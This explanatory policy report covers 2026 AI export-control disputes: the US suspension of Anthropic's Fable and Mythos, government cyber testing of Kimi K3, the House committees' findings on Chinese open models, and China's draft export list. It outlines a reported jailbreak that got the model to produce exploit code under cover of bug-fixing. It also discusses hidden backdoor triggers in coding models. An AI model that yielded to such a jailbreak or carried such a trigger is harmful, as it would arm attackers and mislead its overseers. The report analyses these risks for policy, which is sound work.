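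The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reported that some routine tasks sent to the restored Fable, including coding and debugging, would go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

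The government sought a similar restriction from OpenAI without an export order. It asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed but called the government's reviews unsustainable.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick explained in his first letter that the government feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A company, identified in press reports as Amazon, had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. The fear was that anyone who did so could then have the model find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

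Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser: officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate.

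Some of the evidence from before the dispute also favours the government. UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on a very broad range of requests, although InfoQ (2026) reports that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for flaws without finding one. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. An intelligence service that did so would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and Anthropic might then learn of it only from its own monitoring. A short suspension also does less harm than wrongly allowing access to continue.

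In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic first objected to the evidence, writing that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

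Anthropic also objected to the standard. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to detect them quickly, which was why it required customers' data to be stored for 30 days. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, nobody could release a new model.

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because finding and fixing flaws is ordinary work for a programmer, and an attacker can use the same answer to break in. A demonstration on minor, known flaws therefore can't show whether the technique would also have produced working attacks on serious, unknown ones. Testing that would have required running Fable with the jailbreak, Mythos without safeguards and GPT-5.5 on the same unfamiliar software, and neither side published such a test. If the jailbroken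 Fable had scored about the same as GPT-5.5, Anthropic would have been right that it added little. If it had scored close to Mythos, the government would have had a strong case for suspending it.

The administration's other conduct weakens its case. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. It was also already in court with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but the administration would have been more credible if it had given Anthropic the details in writing or asked a testing body such as CAISI to publish a finding.

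The company's statement supported letting governments block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei had argued in an essay earlier that month that the decision should rest on a third-party assessment.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

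The second provision fits the government's stated fear but is too narrow to justify the breadth of the order. The order also covers ordinary users with no ties to Russian intelligence, including those in Canada, which isn't one of the countries concerned. The government could reply that intelligence officers hide their identities, so a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for the finding of risk, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

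Both provisions also depend on the Commerce Department having an export to control. Under BIS's opinions on remote software, access to Fable looks like a service rather than an export, because the user never receives the weights or source code. The House seems to have read the law the same way, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere use.

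According to a Harvard Law Review article, the department might defend itself by arguing that giving customers access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because they can distil the model. The article counters with the rule on object code. The regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of difficult extraction doesn't count for object code, it is hard to see why it should count for a model.

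Distillation is also a poor justification for an order this broad, because a typical customer's questions would yield almost nothing useful for training another model. An order against bulk collection would fit that concern much better than one against every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might therefore be technology, and sending it to someone abroad would clearly be a release. This is the government's best argument because it connects the law to the actual danger, but it supports a control only on dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Fable's filters couldn't separate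 the dangerous ones from the rest, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

The letter instead named the two models as the controlled items, without identifying the controlled goods or software they were necessary for. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could have published a technical description of the models that concerned it and used 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. Other developers would then at least have known which capabilities would trigger a licence requirement.

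Sanctions law is another possible way to restrict access, since the Treasury already uses emergency powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, those powers don't cover "informational materials", which arguably include a language model's answers. The Treasury would also have to issue a new order.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over it in federal court in Washington on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, which the company used to build its product. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek to block it while the case proceeded.

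Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that the chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. Five days before the suit, members of Congress had raised a similar concern with Lutnick, writing in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that his action seemed to be a significant new use of export powers, with consequences for the wider AI industry.

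The case was still pending on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. Legion got Fable back the next day, so the court may decide there is nothing left to settle. Legion could answer that the government might easily repeat the order, because Lutnick reserved in writing the right to adjust the licence requirements. Without a ruling, a company that sells access to a model abroad can't be sure whether BIS will follow its old opinions on remote access or its new practice, which contradicts them.

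### Checking nationality

A provider can use connection and billing details to help judge a customer's location, but these details don't reveal citizenship. A Brazilian student and an American student in Boston look the same to the provider, while an American working in Berlin looks foreign.

Checking users' nationality is even harder with business customers. Suppose an Ohio company connects Fable to the code editor its 50 engineers use, and three of them are Indian citizens on work visas. Anthropic sees requests from one account and can't tell which engineer sent them. Only the company could separate the three engineers from the others, and it would also have to find every automated process that sends their work to the model. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to trace these connections, including AI agents and internal tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

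If the company buys Claude from a cloud provider or uses it inside another firm's product, even more businesses would have to make the check. An order addressed only to the developer therefore leaves the developer little choice but to switch the model off for everyone.

This worked as an emergency recall. Within hours, the government had stopped all authorised use of both models, including use through resellers and cloud providers that had made no safety promises. But the recall also took the models away from American hospitals and from allied organisations that used Mythos to defend their networks. Until 26 June, the licence requirement also covered the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the jailbreak.

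A nationality check would also do little to stop the people the government feared. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American, steal an account or register a company in Delaware. An American criminal using the same jailbreak would pass the check, and the people it stopped would mostly be honest foreigners.

With more notice, Anthropic could have required passports, as banks do when they open accounts. That might be reasonable for 200 partners that want a model with few safeguards, but it would be slow and intrusive for hundreds of millions of users. A passport check when an account is opened also wouldn't show who uses it later.

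The government moved away from restricting access by nationality within two weeks. The exemption of 26 June depended on the user's organisation, so an Indian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos, while an American at an unlisted one in effect could not, because Anthropic restored access only to approved organisations. That rule is much easier to apply, since Anthropic can check 100 names and each organisation already knows its own staff. But it left out Anthropic's partners abroad, some of them presumably in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls altogether. The published terms of the July return provide for government testing before release and tighter limits on what Fable will do, with no nationality check. Both measures address the jailbreak regardless of who the user is.

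## July–November 2026: governments test models made abroad

The US government could force Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos because Anthropic still held the weights. It has no such power over a model that a Chinese company has published, but it can test the model. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights.

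### Testing without permission

A government needs the developer's help to test a closed model thoroughly. If testers use an ordinary account, filters may block the questions they most want to ask, and the developer may change the model during the tests.

Testers who have a model's weights don't need the developer's consent to test it. They can keep their test questions secret and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and the developer may never learn of the test. The main obstacle is hardware, since the largest open models need a lot of it.

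After a model is published, software companies can use test results to decide which kinds of flaw to fix first, and government agencies and businesses can use them to decide whether to use the model. The government can also compare the results with those for the next release, but it is too late to stop the current one. A bad result before publication might persuade a developer to wait, but Britain and the United States had no obvious legal power to make Moonshot wait.

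### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They therefore had to test K3 before they could download it, and they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted.

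One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, such as crashing the software or reading and writing memory at will. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

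The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. The table combines the joint assessment with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the most cyber-capable open model in June.

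| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, and its entire score came from partial progress. A skilled attacker might be able to finish an incomplete exploit by hand, so the result is more reassuring about misuse by novices than by experts.

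K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than many real networks because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers had built in.

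One success in ten is also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate could be enough for a criminal with many possible victims. Someone who attacked ten similar networks independently would have about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

To measure the American models' full capabilities, the testers turned off system-level safeguards, such as filters, that are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploit development or the network attack. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the models' abilities, but not of what they will do for the public. A user who can't get past the filters on a stronger American model might get more help from K3, though the assessment didn't test this.

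The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks, since Anthropic's filters would have kept most hacking answers out of the training data. Moonshot may also have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

CAISI combines its cyber results on a common scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. K3's score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench.

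The assessment was also narrower than some of CAISI's earlier work. The agency's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber skills, according to NIST. It found that K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The K3 results give governments no information about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

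### How long open models take to catch up

The American government's 2024 study of open weights recommended measuring how far open models trail closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* now does this for hacking. It matched each new open model with the closed frontier model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their releases. The newer leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

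The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Some need only a general technical background, while eight normally need a specialist with ten or more years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

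Chinese models lagged the American frontier by seven months on average from 2023 onward, according to an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mahmood (2026) cited the article in testimony to the House select committee on China. The average compares countries rather than open and closed models. It also covers general capability over several years, so it can't show whether the gap in hacking is now shrinking.

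The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that open models might not repeat those advances with the same lag it had measured for earlier models. If they did, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

Zhipu may have done so in September. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Their foreword didn't name the developer, and an American developer has a commercial interest in how dangerous a Chinese rival appears. The committees also reported that NIST had called the model the most cyber-capable open model so far. NIST's assessment is more independent, but it doesn't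 establish that the model equals Mythos Preview. The committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but a five-month gap is within the range AISI had already measured.

If a dangerous hacking skill first appears in a closed model released in January, AISI's range implies that an open model could have it between May and August. Until then, software companies with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix flaws. They get more time if the developer gives them early access, as Anthropic did for selected partners with Mythos. Four months may be enough to update a web browser but not to replace old hospital equipment.

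Open models are also cheaper, which partly makes up for their weaker performance. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts wouldn't help with a step DeepSeek never manages, and DeepSeek got less far than GLM-5.2 in "The Last Ones". But on tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

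### Safety testing in China

Some Chinese developers do test their models for safety, despite K3's failure to refuse. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its 2025 Nature paper on R1, comparing how R1 and other models responded to harmful requests. Moonshot later published hacking scores for K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts to its training data. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. These efforts are voluntary, and DeepSeek and Moonshot tested models as their developers had built them, not versions that a well-funded attacker had altered.

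China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The tests mainly cover what these services tell Chinese users, including politically forbidden and discriminatory content. The measures exempt development work that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. They also impose no duties on an American or Indonesian company that downloads a model's weights to serve customers elsewhere.

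American federal law doesn't require developers to test open models for dangerous capabilities either, though California has its own rules for the largest developers. The differences between K3 and Claude therefore come from company policy, including whether to publish the weights, at least as much as from national law.

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some observers have expected the Chinese government to force developers to keep their weights private. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that developers were still releasing them openly.

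### Chinese models in American companies

The joint House report of 20 November followed a seven-month investigation. The title of its announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), indicates its tone. The two Republican chairmen who released it, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

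The committees questioned three companies. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its main coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. All three were known or suspected to use Chinese models, so their answers help explain why companies choose these models but can't show how many do.

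The main usage figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If "most" means more than half of those requests, Chinese models received more than 30% of the total.

OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because people who use such a service want to switch between models. A company that buys only from OpenAI has no need for it. The figure also counts tokens rather than money or users. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every closed model cost 30 times as much as every open one, the open models' share of spending would be

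0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) ≈ 5%.

The real share would be higher because most price differences are smaller, but a large majority of tokens could still be a minority of the market by value. The committees warned, however, that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter does not record use by companies that run downloaded models themselves.

Other data support the finding of wide use but don't show how much of it is American. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Developers anywhere can upload these models, and many may have few users. Luong wrote for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, so the count isn't a fully independent check. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that Chinese models seemed to have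 caught up with or passed their global counterparts in capability and adoption. Given the K3 results, that conclusion is easier to defend when Chinese models are compared with other open models than with closed American ones. The committees' claim that Chinese models are widely used is convincing, but nobody has a reliable figure for their use across the American economy.

It is hard to get one because a company can download a model once, fine-tune it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. A hospital that buys the product may not know it contains Qwen. The seller may not know either, if it bought the model from another supplier.

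### Risks that ordinary tests may miss

The committees also found that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. Uren called this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and thought the finding was probably true of any AI system.

The concern is technically reasonable. A developer could in principle give a coding model a hidden trigger, like the one Qi and colleagues used in 2023, that made it write insecure software. Testers who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it, even with the weights. But this shows only that such a model is possible, not that a Chinese company has released one. Yeni Safak notes that the committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. (Their report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.)

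A business can limit the damage without finding the trigger. DoorDash told the committees that it treated a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checked that nobody had tampered with the model files. A company that lets a model change its software or records without such checks takes a larger risk, wherever the model was made.

There is better evidence for a different danger, that attackers will use Chinese models against other people. The committees described breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The victims didn't need to have installed any Chinese AI, so removing Chinese models from American offices would not help prevent a similar attack on an American bank.

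### What the committees recommended

The report has 12 recommendations. Accounts by Yeni Safak and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describe these proposals:

- a national programme to develop American open-weight models
- easier access to trusted American AI for other countries
- a standard for identifying where a model came from
- an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and components in a system
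- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work
- removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with no federal cybersecurity grants to buy them
- systematic government evaluation of Chinese models
- better sharing of information about cyber threats, with a dedicated channel for AI
- a role for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in coordinating reports of AI incidents, and an independent board to investigate serious ones
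- tougher action against unauthorised distillation
- closer scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories
- common standards with allies, without regulation that would hold back American developers

The bill of materials would help most with tracing. If a supplier had to list Qwen as a component, the hospital could look up the government's test results for Qwen before buying the product. But the supplier may have fine-tuned the model since those tests, so the list would need to record any changes and who had tested the altered version. A supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin could leave the model off the list, and checking for this would require a reliable way to recognise a disguised derivative.

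Systematic evaluation would give the government evidence for deciding which models or uses to restrict. In August, a policy article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended building evidence so that government and industry could manage the risks of Chinese models, rather than banning the models or ignoring the risks. It also recommended direct action to weaken China's AI developers (CNAS, 2026). The proposed federal ban goes further than the evidence about K3 supports, because that evidence concerns what users can do with the model rather than whether it harms them. A government may still reasonably keep a rival country's software out of sensitive systems before finding a fault in it, because an attack on those systems could do serious damage.

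The proposal for American open models has the strongest commercial argument. Uren praised it because companies want cheap models they can adapt, and he considers the existing American ones worse than Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, told Smalley that businesses would otherwise choose the lower price over security.

However, one part of the proposal could weaken cyber defence. The committees want American developers of open models to have lawful access to leading closed models for training, which Uren compared to a framework for domestic distillation. Defenders now have months before a closed model's abilities appear in an open one, and this access could shorten that time. The government could reduce the risk by excluding hacking and biological weapons from the training data, and by testing the new models after deliberately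 harmful fine-tuning.

Congress has enacted none of the report's recommendations. Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the chairmen's party will lose control of both chambers and Democrats will decide in January which proposals to pursue. The executive branch had already banned one company, DeepSeek, from federal civilian systems in October.

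Anysphere may stop using Chinese models in Cursor, its coding platform, even if no law requires it. The company told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It also has a commercial reason to switch, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

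## October–November 2026: China's draft export list and the US rule on rented computing

While the House committees were finishing their report on Chinese models used in America, China and the United States drew up new export rules. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of the largest Chinese models. On 16 November, BIS released a rule on data centres outside the United States that rent computing power on advanced American chips to Chinese companies.

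### What China's draft covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, explains that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance of world production gives it leverage over other countries.

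Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the main ones, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes them.

| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
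|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data" |
| Hacking | Tools above set thresholds that write malicious code, disguise it and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Agents | High-performance agents for those same sensitive settings | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels |
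| Large models | None | Core technology of models that pass any one of three thresholds |
| Hardware | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core technology" includes a model's finished weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign affiliate even if it never sent the model.

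### Three thresholds and a separate test for data

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

Reports differ on how these conditions relate to "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction applies to models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a company that trained a 3-trillion-parameter model entirely on public text could export it freely.

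The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the data test and the three thresholds as separate grounds for control, and ChinaTalk and Akin also describe the thresholds without a data condition. The draft's exceptions support the firm's reading. A model trained on important data is exempt from the data test if that data is lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as keeping the model from reproducing it. The firm points out that these exceptions don't release a model from the other controls. If the draft combined the data test and the thresholds into a single test, an exception to the data part would release the model altogether.

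At present, the parameter threshold matters most. ChinaTalk, using estimates from Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

A model can be far above one threshold and far below the other because large Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter for each token, its training would reach 10^26 FLOP only after

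10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or 160 trillion. Total parameters are therefore a better guide to which Chinese models are the most advanced, though a developer can choose the number. A company that wanted to avoid the licence could stop at 1.9 trillion and spend more on training. The threshold will also cover more models as developers build larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

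The top-ten condition is the hardest to apply. It relies on public rankings by "mainstream" testing organisations and large platforms but does not name any, and those rankings often differ. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, training efficiency, safety performance and how often people use the model worldwide. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model ranked among the world's safest, or because a cheap model of moderate ability was heavily used.

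### Which ways of reaching foreign users count as exports

In answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways for a Chinese company to offer a private model with 2.5 trillion parameters abroad, assuming none of the outright bans applies.

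| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Gives a Brazilian bank the weights to run on the bank's servers | Export; needs a licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud in Singapore | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
| Sells API access from servers in China | Not controlled |
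| Offers the model through an app, a website or online business software | Not controlled |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Not controlled |
| Keeps offering weights it has already published | Not controlled |

An automatic licence still requires an application, but the ministry says a company can essentially export as soon as it has filed. Akin notes that some details of these simplified procedures aren't public. Until the final rules appear, a company planning to publish a large model can't know what it must submit or on what grounds officials could refuse.

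The arrangement protects China's open-weight releases and gives the ministry a record of them. If Beijing later decided that a model was too valuable or dangerous to publish, it could take open releases off the automatic track without designing a new system. It would have to do this before the model was published, because technology already in the public domain is exempt.

ChinaTalk observes that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The exemption covers only what a company has disclosed. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, so anyone may keep sharing them, but unpublished training code or checkpoints for K3 could still need a licence.

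The draft does not cover hosted access, even when it restricts the underlying model. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same approach in the biomedical items, which separate control of a reusable technology from the products and services built on it. This approach makes sense if the aim is to keep technology under Chinese control, but it does much less to prevent misuse, since an attacker can use a hosted model without learning how it works. The draft's treatment of API access also would not stop a foreign rival from distilling a Chinese model through its API.

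The hacking items are closer to a test of danger because they apply to what a technology can do. It's less clear how they would apply to a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the exploit tasks in Moonshot's own test. If officials classed the model as AI-assisted flaw discovery, Moonshot would need a licence but might still be able to use the automatic procedure for a public release. If they classed it as banned malicious-code technology, Moonshot could not use that procedure, which Akin describes as available only for restricted items.

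### Registration, DeepSeek and MiniMax

Only the new registration duty took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no similar interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let a foreign party become its owner or actual controller. The commerce ministry can add other cases. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is listed. On the form, they give details such as the recipient and end use, and answer a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this question may be aimed at open-weight releases and code shared within a corporate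 group.

The duty to register a change of control recalls the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence under the final rules, even if the company being bought has already moved its registration abroad.

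On 22 October, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". News agencies reported this as government approval in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. MiniMax then confirmed a narrower version to Reuters, saying it had registered with the commerce ministry the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

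Registration notifies the government of an export. It is separate from licensing, which was still only a proposal for these items, so "approval" is too strong a word. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state media post didn't identify any model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations. DeepSeek had not replied to Reuters when the agency first reported the story.

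The two cases are also weak evidence of how officials would treat the largest models. Neither company had released a model above 2 trillion parameters by 20 October, so their models would need licences only if they ranked in the top ten or fell under another item on the list. An application to publish a model the size of Kimi K3 would be a better test of whether officials really grant automatic licences automatically.

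The public comment period closed on 15 November. In an article dated 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to treat the proposed simplified procedures as exemptions already in force.

### Beijing's reasons and the doubts about them

The commerce ministry gave safety as one reason for including the AI items. It said that non-state groups could use tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Chinese analysts quoted in the article said China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it, so its rules have to cover both.

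Others see the list mainly as a way to gain control over valuable technology. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the move was "more than routine maintenance", because it concerns industries where China has a growing advantage. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a response to Western governments' own demands for control over key technologies.

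The thresholds for large models fit the second explanation better. They are based on a model's size, computing and rank, and apply regardless of how strong its safeguards are. If preventing misuse were the main purpose, it would be odd to require a full licence to give weights to one known bank while offering an automatic licence to publish them to everyone. However, the hacking items address a real danger, and governments elsewhere have also used training compute as a rough guide to risk.

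The uncertainty would hurt companies. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, and foreign customers may hesitate to depend on a supplier whose next model could need permission to leave China. Yuyuantantian said that AI companies could carry on business as usual. This is probably true of most models today, but developers plan much larger ones.

### The American rule on rented chips

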